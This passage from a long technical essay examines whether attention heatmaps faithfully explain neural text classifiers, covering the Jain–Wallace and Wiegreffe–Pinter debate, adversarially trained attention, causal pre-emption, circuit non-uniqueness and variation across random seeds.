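Training might matter because it makes a large learned weight evidence that the position was useful. On a positive review, training raises the score of each position in proportion to αₜ(θ · hₜ − θ · c), so it tends to move weight towards hidden states that support the correct verdict. A substitute weight isn't produced by this process, so its size isn't evidence that the position was useful.

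The strength of the sign depends on the ratings. In "superb but slow", with weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 and ratings of 3, 1 and −1, the expression is 0.77 for "superb". If the LSTM has mixed the context so that the ratings are 2.3, 2.1 and 1.8, the expression falls to 0.09, and the pressure on that score is about eight times weaker. If all the ratings were equal, the expression would be zero, and the correction for this text would not change the module's scores.

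The evidence from training is therefore weakest for the texts where substitute weights are easiest to find. In those texts, the learned weights may depend more on other texts, or on the random numbers that training started from, than on anything useful in the text itself. When Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained their models from different starting points, the weights for negative Diabetes cases varied widely.

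The stronger view that training itself makes the attention weights explanatory is hard to defend. Suppose someone copies every parameter of the trained classifier into a new network that has never processed a training text. The copy computes the same hidden states, attention weights and predictions as the original. If the attention weights explain the original's classification of a review, they explain the copy's equally well, even though the copy was never trained to attend to "waste".

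Training a model to compute its attention weights is not enough to make them an explanation either. Training also shaped every gate in the LSTM, and nobody treats a gate's value as the reason for a prediction just because training shaped it.

In both the original and the copy, the hidden states determine the attention weights, and those weights affect the output. An explanation can describe this connection without referring to the parameters' history, but it then has to include more than the weights.

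### What a heatmap can still show

Jain replied to the objection in a blog post, which the 2023 talk with Wiegreffe summarises. Jain agrees that the valid primitive is the attention model rather than the heatmap, and asks "why show heat-maps over a handful of examples?" A heatmap shows the weights for one text but leaves out the hidden states, the attention module and the output layer, which Wiegreffe and Pinter say must not be separated from the weights.

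The reply is good, but it doesn't fully turn the objection against those who raise it. An ordinary heatmap displays the weights without replacing them, so its numbers still come from the trained module, and a reader who knows this can infer something from them. One can therefore trust a display of the learned weights and reject the substitutes without contradiction.

From the weights of any two positions, a reader can use the ratio formula in reverse to calculate the difference between the module's scores for them, but can't infer anything else about the module. The weights don't show which features of the hidden state led to a high score, because that depends on the module's parameters.

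They also don't show what the weight did to the output, since that depends on the ratings. In the three-position example, the same weights, and so the same heatmap, went with two different sets of ratings. Moving the large weight to the second position hardly changes the prediction with one set but reverses it with the other.

An explanation based on the whole attention model would look quite different. With an averaging encoder and a fixed query, each word w in the vocabulary has one score s_w and one rating r_w, which hold in every text. The entire classifier then reduces to a list with two numbers for each word, and its prediction for any text is

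ŷ = σ( Σ exp(s_w) r_w / Σ exp(s_w) )

with both sums running over the words of the text. A reader with this list could work out every prediction and see what would change it. A heatmap shows only part of this, for one text at a time: it depends on the scores and omits the ratings. For an LSTM, no such list exists, because both numbers vary with the context.

So the "not a primitive" argument counts against concluding from a heatmap that "waste" was responsible for the verdict. It still allows the weaker conclusion that the module gave the hidden state at "waste" a large share of the average. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves claim only partial transparency for attention, on the grounds that it provides an understandable weighting of hidden states.

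In the same summary, Jain also asks why anyone would expect the weights to correspond to words when the encoder has already mixed in the context. Pointing to training does not answer that question, because training fits the module to hidden states and never to words by themselves.

### The tests that Wiegreffe and Pinter accept

Wiegreffe and Pinter call the correlation tests convincing and do not apply their objection to them. Their earlier blog post had criticised those tests on statistical grounds, which the 2023 talk lists as an unsuitable rank correlation and missing baselines. But the gradients in Jain and Wallace also treat the weights as fixed, so they leave out the input's effect on the output through the weights.

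The objection that an altered network is no longer a trained model is weak against gradients. A gradient describes very small changes around a state that the trained model reaches with its learned attention weights in place, whereas swapping the weights can move the network far from that state. But if attention weights explain a prediction only through their link to the module that computes them, a gradient calculated with that link cut is as unsuitable as a swap that cuts it.

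Wiegreffe and Pinter can accept that the correlation is weak without giving up their objection, provided that they rely on the leave-one-out results as evidence. Leave-one-out avoids the difficulty because it reruns the whole model, including the attention module. Jain and Wallace note in a footnote that its results "do not have this complication". For the LSTMs, gradients and leave-one-out also agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by an average of more than 0.2 in Kendall's τ.

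Some researchers think neither side should have accepted this kind of test. Bibal and colleagues report that Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods and found only slight agreement between the methods. Neely's team concluded that agreement with other methods should not be a criterion. That would remove the one part of the original case against attention on which the two sides agreed.

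One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's own tests separates the weights from their module even more thoroughly. They take the weights that the LSTM model computed and impose them on a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. This network is trained with the imposed weights in place, which satisfies the demand for retraining, but the weights are fixed numbers that no part of the network computes. The test makes sense only if learned weights can mean something apart from the module that produced them.

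The position that fits all their experiments is therefore milder than "Attention Distribution is not a Primitive" suggests. They accept weights fixed from outside the model if the rest of the network is trained with those weights in place, and they ask that any alternative to the learned weights come from a model that computes weights for every text.

### Two assumptions about faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to different assumptions about what makes an explanation faithful. One, which they call the prediction assumption, is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. They connect Jain and Wallace with this assumption because swapping the attention weights, one text at a time, gives different explanations of similar decisions.

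The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Wiegreffe and Pinter's criticism relies more heavily on this assumption. That accounts for much of the argument over counterexamples, in which one side thinks a different set of weights for a single text is enough and the other demands a second model.

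The diagnosis only loosely fits Jain and Wallace's experiment, where the text stays the same and the attention module still gives one explanation for it. The second explanation comes from the search. This counts as a failure under the prediction assumption only if one already accepts the search's result as an explanation that attention could have given, which Wiegreffe and Pinter deny.

The prediction assumption is doubtful anyway, given evidence from Ju and colleagues. They trained a model that first selects about a fifth of the words in a sentence and then classifies the sentence from those words alone, so we know which words it used. They then searched for near-synonym replacements that changed the selection as much as possible while keeping the prediction the same.

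With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of SST sentences had a version whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% replaced, 50.5% did. The same prediction for nearly the same sentence can evidently depend on different words, and an explanation that changed to match would be correct.

Sorting programs are an even simpler counterexample to the model assumption, because two of them can use different methods and always return the same result. If two classifiers can do the same, a faithful explanation method should explain them differently. Finding a second model with the same predictions but different attention therefore shows that predictions don't determine attention. It doesn't show whether each model's attention describes that model correctly.

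Jacovi and Goldberg set out these assumptions without defending them. They note that researchers mostly use the assumptions to prove methods unfaithful by counterexample. They expect such proofs always to succeed, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and must be wrong somewhere. They want researchers to measure instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a range of inputs. The contrast between positive and negative predictions on Diabetes shows why the range of inputs matters.

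The two sides have since moved towards this view. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a short account of Wiegreffe and Pinter's work, warns against "a one-size-fits-all stance" on attention. In the 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe conclude that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They add that researchers must convince their audience that the conditions they test for are meaningful.

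## Does a second heatmap that fits the output refute the first?

If the attention module could have produced the substitute weights, the objection about detaching them no longer applies. Even then, the substitute weights would count against the learned ones only if attention explanations must be exclusive, meaning that no very different one should fit the same output equally well.

Jain and Wallace assume that an explanation must be exclusive when they treat any weights that leave the prediction unchanged as "equally plausible as explanations". Wiegreffe and Pinter reply, under the heading "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity", that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation". Substitute weights exist because so many weights are free to vary, but that doesn't show that the original explanation still holds once substitutes are found.

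Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their search may find a second explanation that is just as plausible, in which case attention would give a sufficient rationale but not an exhaustive one. They think this may be acceptable in some settings, but maintain that when there are several plausible explanations, a model should highlight all of them.

### Different numbers, same sum

An adding machine that receives 3 and 4 shows 7. It would also have shown 7 for 5 and 2, but 3 and 4 are still the reason for this result because they are the numbers the machine added. The same is true of any function that gives the same output for several inputs, including the 2019 classifier.

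The mere existence of an alternative does not refute an explanation, or very few explanations would survive. Many other scathing reviews would also have received a score of 0.01, but the words of the "waste" review can still explain its score. "Waste" and "was" also do not compete in the way Jain and Wallace suggest. The two heatmaps can both be right because they describe different computations. In the first, the network gave most of the weight to the hidden state at "waste", and in the second, an experimenter gave it to the hidden state at "was".

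The search for substitutes can succeed even when the output depends heavily on the weights, because it can adjust every weight in the text until the output is back where it started. In the same way, changing the 3 to 5 keeps the sum at 7 if the 4 drops to 2, but gives 9 if the 4 stays.

In the "superb but slow" example, the words have ratings of 3, 1 and −1 and learned weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Weights of 0.42, 0.58 and 0 give exactly the same output, and the heatmap now highlights "but". However, every exact substitute for this text gives "superb" a weight between 0.42 and 0.71, so the prediction needs a large weight on that word. This is the most useful thing a reader can learn from the full set of substitutes, and the heatmap that differs most from the learned one doesn't show it.

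### Causes with a back-up

Philosophers have studied the same inference in the theory of causation. In *Causation* (1973), David Lewis starts from the thought that a cause is "something that makes a difference", meaning that the effect would not have happened without it. Jain and Wallace apply much the same test to attention when they expect a model's output to change with its attention weights.

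Lewis accepts that an event caused an effect if the effect would not have happened without it, but he rejects the converse, because a cause can have a back-up. In an example from *Causation as Influence* (Lewis 2004), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, but Suzy's throw clearly shattered it and Billy's did not. Lewis calls this pre-emption. Hitchcock (2007) considers none of the many attempts to build such cases into a theory of causation entirely satisfactory, but that is a problem with the theories, and nobody takes Billy's throw as proof that Suzy's did nothing.

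Billy's rock was in the air too, but that doesn't stop Suzy's throw from being the cause. Substitute attention weights give even less reason to deny that the original weights caused the output, because the substitutes were not in the network when it classified the review.

The comparison with Billy works better for individual words, since all their hidden states are present at once. Suppose the three positions rated 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0 hold the words "superb", "gripping" and "overlong", with learned weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. "Superb" contributes 1.60 to the output score of 1.69, "gripping" adds 0.19 and "overlong" subtracts 0.10. If an experimenter removes "superb" from the average, keeps the other hidden states as they are, and lets softmax divide all the weight between the two remaining words, each gets 0.5, and the probability of a positive review falls from 0.84 to 0.61. The prediction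 stays positive because the contribution from "gripping" rises from 0.19 to 0.95.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a similar case, in which two assassins take aim at a dictator and the second, a back-up, holds fire on seeing the first shoot. In the classifier, the high score of "superb" keeps the weight of "gripping" low, and removing "superb" raises it. The match is imperfect, since "gripping" contributed a little even when "superb" was present. But the fact that "gripping" can serve as a back-up clearly doesn't show that "superb" had no effect.

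If the two words of praise had received equal weights, neither would have had a better claim to be the cause. Philosophers call this symmetrical overdetermination. Lewis leaves open whether each is then a cause or neither is, but says we can still call the combination a cause. That fits the example, because every exact substitute gives "superb" and "gripping" a combined weight between 0.90 and 0.93. Concluding that the praise produced the verdict would therefore be right under every substitute, but singling out "superb" would be right under only some.

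Jain and Wallace's demand that the model highlight all plausible explanations makes sense for such a text. But a heatmap that shaded both words equally would misrepresent an average in which "superb" had eight times the weight of "gripping". A single heatmap cannot show both what the network used and everything that would have been enough to produce the output.

### Why this output and not another?

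There is a better argument for requiring an explanation to be exclusive than the existence of substitutes. Someone who asks why a model classified a review as positive usually wants to know what made the verdict positive rather than negative. If very different attention weights would all have led to the same verdict, the weights didn't make that difference, and knowing them doesn't answer the question.

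Thorough context mixing produces this situation. In the mixed version of "superb but slow", no attention distribution can take the probability below 0.86. The model classifies the review as positive because the output layer scores all three hidden states highly. The learned weights are accurate and took part in the computation, but they explain only why the probability is 0.90 rather than, say, 0.88. They don't explain why the review was classified as positive, which is what the reader wants to know.

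The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Douglas Ehring. Jones puts potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts explain why the flame is purple rather than yellow, but they don't explain the ignition.

Lewis's later theory can separate these cases. In it, one event influences another if a substantial range of "not-too-distant alterations" to the first would alter whether, when or how the second happens. In his example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey whoever ranks higher. The soldiers would have acted differently if the major had given a different order, but not if only the sergeant had.

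We can apply this test to attention by moving 0.1 of the attention weight from "superb" to "slow". This lowers the probability from 0.86 to 0.81 when the ratings are 3, 1 and −1. With the mixed ratings of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.8, the drop is less than 0.005, so the weights are in much the same position as the sergeant.

By this standard, searching for the most different substitute is a poor test, because it seeks the most distant alteration and needs only one. Critics of Lewis object that his theory needs a measure of how distant is too distant, and the same problem would arise for attention. Random shuffles are also large changes, but they sample many alternatives without tuning them to preserve the output. The small median changes in output that Jain and Wallace found for many texts are therefore better evidence for their view than the substitutes with a JSD near 0.69. Positive predictions on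 Diabetes pass the shuffle test, so the weights help explain those predictions.

### Plausible stories and faithful reports

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept part of this defence. In their view, the requirement does not apply if an explanation only has to be plausible, because one plausible account of a decision does not make another false or meaningless. They add that testing plausibility would require human judges, whom Jain and Wallace did not consult.

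Wiegreffe and Pinter call the exclusivity requirement "well-defined" for faithful explanation and see value in the idea of testing alternative weights. They reason that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, analysing its attention doesn't tell us how it gets from inputs to outputs. They end by warning anyone who hopes to find the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model in its attention.

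This concession weakens the slogan "an explanation; not the explanation". Jain and Wallace were testing whether attention is faithful, so a reply that holds only for plausible explanations does not address their criticism.

On the other hand, the concession goes further than necessary. The network computes only one attention distribution for a given text, and a report of those weights is correct even if a thousand others would have led to the same output. In that limited sense, the learned weights are already exclusive. A faithful explanation of the prediction requires both an accurate report of the weights and some dependence of the prediction on them, and the alternative distributions call only the dependence into question.

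### How unique are other explanations of networks?

If exclusivity is a fair requirement, other explanations of neural networks should be able to meet it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm a network runs and which of its parts perform each step. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the field's own criteria single out one such explanation, using networks small enough to check almost every candidate.

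Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested its circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that lead from input to output, by running each one with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' values. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

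They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could implement their steps. They tested each match by intervention, accepting it only if changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. Both algorithms had matches that passed, 159 in total.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Searches that began with circuits never found exactly one explanation, and those that began with algorithms found exactly one in under 2% of networks. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes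 handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Requiring an explanation to be exclusive would thus rule out these explanations as well as attention heatmaps. One could conclude that neither kind explains anything. Méloux and colleagues instead ask what an explanation is for. In their view, several may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a model, but someone who wants a single account needs stricter criteria. They doubt that choosing the simplest candidate would be enough.

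Similar results exist for language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 chooses the correct one of two names to complete a sentence. They trained a search to find a circuit, a small set of connections that could do the task alone, then repeated it with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Both scored 100%. Over twenty runs, the circuits used 7,382 different connections, and only 11 appeared in every circuit.

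Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is meaningful but that none is *the* mechanism. They distinguish their circuits from known back-up parts, which become active only when the main ones fail, and hold that theirs are all active in normal operation. Yet their figures don't fit simple overdetermination, in which removing one sufficient cause leaves another to produce the same effect. When they deleted the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. Each circuit can do the task alone, but that doesn't show that the intact network relies on it separately.

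Another of their experiments shows that testing parts one at a time can make important parts look unimportant. They found a set of three connections that alone achieved 86.7% on the task. Deleting any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two lowered it to about 31%.

Alternatives can be more common for some questions than for others. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about only the first step. In 28 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba, to the final answer, Scar.

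Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups that shared no neurons could each change the answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been relatively unsure, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been confident. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.) In the other nine confident cases, any two groups that changed the answer shared at least one neuron. What the alternatives share can be informative, as with "superb" in the exact substitutes.

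Circuits can also differ in their connections without being rival explanations. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect real differences, since it found one in small networks trained to follow two separate rules. Chen and colleagues found almost no common core, even without the penalty. They used a different task and mostly a different search method, so it is still unsettled how much valid circuits share.

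Two heatmaps can differ only superficially, as with the two occurrences of "garden" in the bAbI story, so a large Jensen-Shannon divergence between them doesn't establish that they offer rival explanations.

Uniqueness isn't enough to make an explanation informative. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and other large components were very consistent within a task, but deleting a task's own circuit lowered accuracy about as much as deleting another task's circuit. Such a circuit may be stable and necessary, yet it does little to explain why the model did this task rather than a different one. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent.

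It also matters how freely one can search for a fit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. They also achieved a perfect match on the two-names task with language models whose parameters were still random. Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this. A perfect fit from an unrestricted search is therefore poor evidence for an explanation, and Jain and Wallace's searches, run separately for each text, were also very free.

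## Can a whole model be trained to attend elsewhere and predict the same?

Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted an alternative to the learned attention weights that a model could actually compute. Instead of searching for weights one text at a time, they trained a complete second model with its own LSTM, attention module and output layer. This trained adversary has to reproduce the predictions of the ordinarily trained base model while attending to different positions. For each text, the loss that training tries to reduce is

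L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a stands for the adversary and b for the base model. The TVD term penalises any difference between the two predictions, and the KL term rewards attention that is far from the base model's. The number λ, which the experimenter chooses, sets how much change in the predictions the adversary may trade for more distant attention.

The adversary must use one set of parameters for every text. It is also trained on one set of texts and tested on another, whereas Jain and Wallace's search could tune the attention weights to the same text on which they measured the result.

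The values of λ are tiny because KL, unlike JSD, has no upper limit. It grows fastest when the adversary puts weight on positions that have almost no weight in the base model. Moving all the attention to a position with a base weight of 0.001 gives a KL of ln 1000, or about 6.9. At λ = 0.0008, the reward for this is about 0.0055, so the move improves the adversary's objective as long as it changes the prediction by less than 0.0055.

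Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries on four datasets. They left out the two news datasets because a model with equal attention weights at every position did almost as well on them as one with learned weights. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether attention explains a prediction if the model hardly needs attention.

### How close the adversaries came

For each dataset, the table shows the adversary with the best F1 score among those with an average JSD above 0.4. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. The last column comes from a control run with λ = 0, in which the second model was trained only to copy the predictions.

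| Dataset | Base model F1 | Adversary F1 | Adversary TVD | Adversary JSD | TVD with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 | 0.012 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 | 0.008 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 | 0.032 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 | 0.011 |

The adversaries classify about as well as the base models, but their attention weights are very different from the base models'. For comparison, the JSD between weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) is only 0.31, even though the largest weight has moved to another word.

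Even the control models, which only had to copy the predictions, didn't copy them perfectly. Compared with those runs, distant attention added just 0.003 to the TVD on Diabetes and IMDb, 0.004 on SST and 0.009 on the anaemia summaries.

These figures are averages, whereas Jain and Wallace required every substitute to stay within 0.01 of the original prediction. An average TVD of 0.014 on IMDb could mean that the prediction for every review moved by 1.4 percentage points, or that the predictions for about 60 of the 4,356 test reviews switched completely and the rest stayed the same. The Diabetes average mostly reflects patients without the diagnosis, who make up 80% of the test set.

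Individual results are also noisy. On SST, raising λ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the JSD from 0.150 to 0.514. On IMDb, raising it from 0.0004 to 0.0005 lowered the JSD from 0.202 to 0.141. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the test set to choose checkpoints for the SST models, which may make those results look slightly better than they are. Differences in the third decimal place mean little, but the general pattern doesn't depend on such details.

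### The price of distant attention

Training adversaries with different values of λ produces a curve, with JSD on the horizontal axis and TVD on the vertical. If attention is easy to manipulate, the curve starts nearly flat and steepens only towards the end (a convex shape). If the predictions depend closely on the learned weights, even a small move away from them is expensive, and the curve rises steeply from the start (a concave shape). Four of the ten settings for IMDb show the convex pattern:

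| λ | JSD | TVD | F1 | Added TVD per 0.1 of JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 | – |
| 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 | 0.004 |
| 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 | 0.021 |

Most of the curves look like this, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their shape "does lend support to the claim that attention scores are easily manipulable". On SST, the JSD could rise almost without limit with no real change in the predictions, and a model with equal weights everywhere achieved an even better trade-off between JSD and prediction change than the trained adversaries. The exception is again the positive class of Diabetes, where the curve is close to concave. Wiegreffe and Pinter had expected this for a task that consists of detecting a few telling words.

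They still regard the effect in Jain and Wallace's experiment as "a considerable exaggeration", because the separately found substitutes lie well below the curve. At a similar JSD, these substitutes change the predictions much less than any trained adversary does. On an IMDb review that praises "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", for example, the separate search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary kept several words above 0.1. All the models gave the review a probability of more than 99.8% of being positive, which should have left plenty of room to move the weights.

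The concession matters more than the complaint, because an LSTM can evidently learn very different attention for thousands of unseen reviews and still predict almost the same. The need for a single set of parameters is therefore a weaker obstacle than the "not a primitive" argument might suggest. The exaggeration mainly concerns the end of the curve, where JSD approaches its maximum, and even there the F1 score on IMDb was only 0.014 below the base model's. According to Meister and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) also showed that people can train a model's attention to give deceptive explanations.

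Wiegreffe herself later presented a less favourable reading of the curves in a 2023 talk with Jain. They first said that a fast rise in prediction difference supports using attention as a faithful explanation. They then offered another interpretation, that the results do not support this use because the differences on the vertical axis are small and attention varies a lot between ordinary training runs. The IMDb figures fit this second reading better. The whole curve runs from a TVD of 0.011 to 0.039, so even its steep part covers changes that would not alter most predicted labels.

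### How much attention varies without an adversary

Training starts from random parameters, so repeating it gives a somewhat different model each time. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different random seeds, the numbers that determine those starting parameters, and compared their attention with the base model's. They argue that an adversary is remarkable only if its attention differs from the base model's more than an ordinary retrained model's does.

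The attention weights were surprisingly stable on SST. For negative Diabetes cases, they varied so much that the very different alternative weights Jain and Wallace had found there seem "less impressive", in Wiegreffe and Pinter's words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter treat this baseline variation as background noise, but a sceptic could equally count it as evidence against using attention as an explanation. If ordinarily trained models already make the same prediction for a patient while attending differently, then the prediction does not determine the attention weights, and no adversarial training is needed to show this.

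Other teams found more variation between random seeds. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained convolutional and LSTM classifiers on most of the same datasets, using ten seeds for each. (This is Rishabh Jain, not the Sarthak Jain of Jain and Wallace.) On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed from one seed to another. Results were especially unstable on the Diabetes dataset, and the LSTMs were somewhat less stable than the convolutional networks.

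*Stable and Explainable Attention*, or *SEAT* (2022), also reports instability on SST, where attention weights had looked stable to Wiegreffe and Pinter. JSD values between seeds had a heavy-tailed distribution, so unusually many sentences received very different weights. Both findings can be true if most sentences keep roughly the same weights and a minority do not.

Madhyastha and Jain found that gradients, which they calculated without cutting the weight route, also vary with the seed, as does LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on altered versions of a text. Three such different methods probably all vary because the models themselves differ. Part of the variation comes from how the models are trained. When Madhyastha and Jain averaged the parameters over successive training steps, the differences in attention between seeds shrank, by about 60% in one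 of their comparisons, with little effect on accuracy.

Work on other kinds of data supports the idea that equally good models can rely on different evidence. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on tables and images, varying either the initial parameters, the order of the training data, or dropout (which randomly switches off units during training). Networks that gave the same answer for the same input often differed in the features that seemed to support it. On the tables, changing the initial parameters usually produced the least agreement. The researchers inferred the important features from four explanation methods and warn that such results don't establish what caused a network's answer.

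If models retrained with different seeds decide in different ways, variation in their attention is not evidence that attention misdescribes any of them. But the variation does mean that one model's heatmap can't be read as the reason any good model would make the same prediction. A doctor who looks at a heatmap of a discharge summary learns at most about the model in use, and the next version may attend to something else.

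In transformers, the amount of variation depends on which layer and which component one compares. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 designs of small language model, changing only the random seed. They matched each attention head with the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention weights were most similar. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was close to the maximum of 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The hidden states that pass from layer to layer were more stable than the heads. Training with AdamW, which keeps the parameters small, made the heads considerably more consistent across copies.

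The total attention that each token receives is more consistent. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compares these totals across 67 language models from different developers, summing over all heads and giving more weight to heads that write larger vectors. Each model's totals had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, but 0.02 with their consensus on a different document, so the agreement depends on the text.

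Maiorca and colleagues also prove that, under a smoothness assumption, two language models with nearly the same next-token predictions must react similarly to small changes in their input. In one model they examined closely, these reactions correlated with the attention totals at about 0.64. Matching all of a language model's predictions is far stricter than matching one number per film review, because a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every position. But nobody had trained these 67 models to attend differently, and the proof covers the reactions, not the attention weights. An adversary could still try to break the correlation between them.

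### The hidden states change too

The main objection to the trained adversary is that retraining changes the hidden states along with the attention weights. A weight of 0.8 on the fifth word may then apply to different information in the two models, even though both heatmaps shade the same word.

In the earlier example with ratings of 2.0, −1.0 and −1.0, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gave a score of 1.4, and fixed hidden states left the heatmap almost no room to change. A retrained LSTM can carry the content of the first word one step to the right. The ratings become −1.0, 2.0 and −1.0, the attention module learns weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the score is again 1.4:

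0.1 × (−1.0) + 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 1.4

The JSD between the two heatmaps is 0.31, yet both models base the verdict on the same word. This can easily happen with an LSTM, which is designed to carry information from one position to the next. A large JSD can therefore mean either that the adversary uses different evidence or that it has stored the same evidence at a different position.

Meister and colleagues ran their experiment with and without retraining. In the frozen version, they kept all the parameters of a trained model and optimised the attention to be as different as possible from the original. In the other version, they trained a new model from scratch, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had. They did this for LSTMs and for small transformers with two layers of one head each. The table gives the accuracy, with the JSD from the original attention in brackets.

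| Model and dataset | Ordinary model | Frozen parameters | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.90 | 0.76 (0.67) | 0.90 (0.67) |
| LSTM, SST | 0.82 | 0.76 (0.62) | 0.82 (0.61) |
| LSTM, baseball or hockey | 0.91 | 0.78 (0.67) | 0.91 (0.67) |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.89 | 0.71 (0.62) | 0.87 (0.64) |
| Transformer, SST | 0.79 | 0.76 (0.57) | 0.78 (0.57) |
| Transformer, baseball or hockey | 0.91 | 0.87 (0.62) | 0.92 (0.62) |

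The frozen LSTM lost 14 percentage points on IMDb, while the retrained one lost none at almost the same distance from the original attention. Meister and colleagues reason that a model needs the same information to be equally accurate, so the retrained model has probably redistributed that information among its hidden states.

The drop in accuracy with frozen parameters is consistent with the results of Jain and Wallace, who also kept the hidden states fixed but found distant weights that barely affected the output. Their tolerance ruled out any substitute that moved the prediction noticeably, so their method could hardly lower accuracy. Meister and colleagues used Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss, which has no such limit, so the search can settle on weights that give a wrong answer if the gain in distance is large enough. The 14-point drop therefore comes from pushing attention nearly to the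 maximum distance on every text, including those where the prediction depends on attention.

Their description also leaves unclear whether the frozen search adjusted each text's attention weights directly or through a shared attention module. If it used a module, some of the loss could come from the module's limits rather than the hidden states. They inferred the redistribution from accuracy, without tracing where the information went. A long film review often gives several reasons for the same verdict, so a retrained model could keep its accuracy by relying on another passage.

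Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tested whether hidden states with higher attention weights are more informative about the model's output. They ranked the positions in each text by attention weight and grouped the hidden states from all texts by rank. For each group they estimated the mutual information with the output, which measures how much the hidden states reveal about the model's prediction. If attention picks out the informative states, the top-ranked group should have the most mutual information and each later group less.

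For ordinary LSTMs with additive attention, the two rankings agreed closely, with an average weighted Kendall's τ of 0.92. Wen and colleagues then trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss on seven classification datasets. Agreement fell by only 0.02 to 0.09, so the adversaries still gave their largest weights to their own most informative hidden states.

Wen and colleagues conclude that attention is robust to this kind of manipulation. That holds for hidden states, but they acknowledge that their analysis does not extend to the input words, which are what a heatmap shades. The result fits well with redistribution, since the informative states seem to have moved to wherever the adversary attends. This is partly expected, because training corrects heavily weighted hidden states the most and so tends to make them informative.

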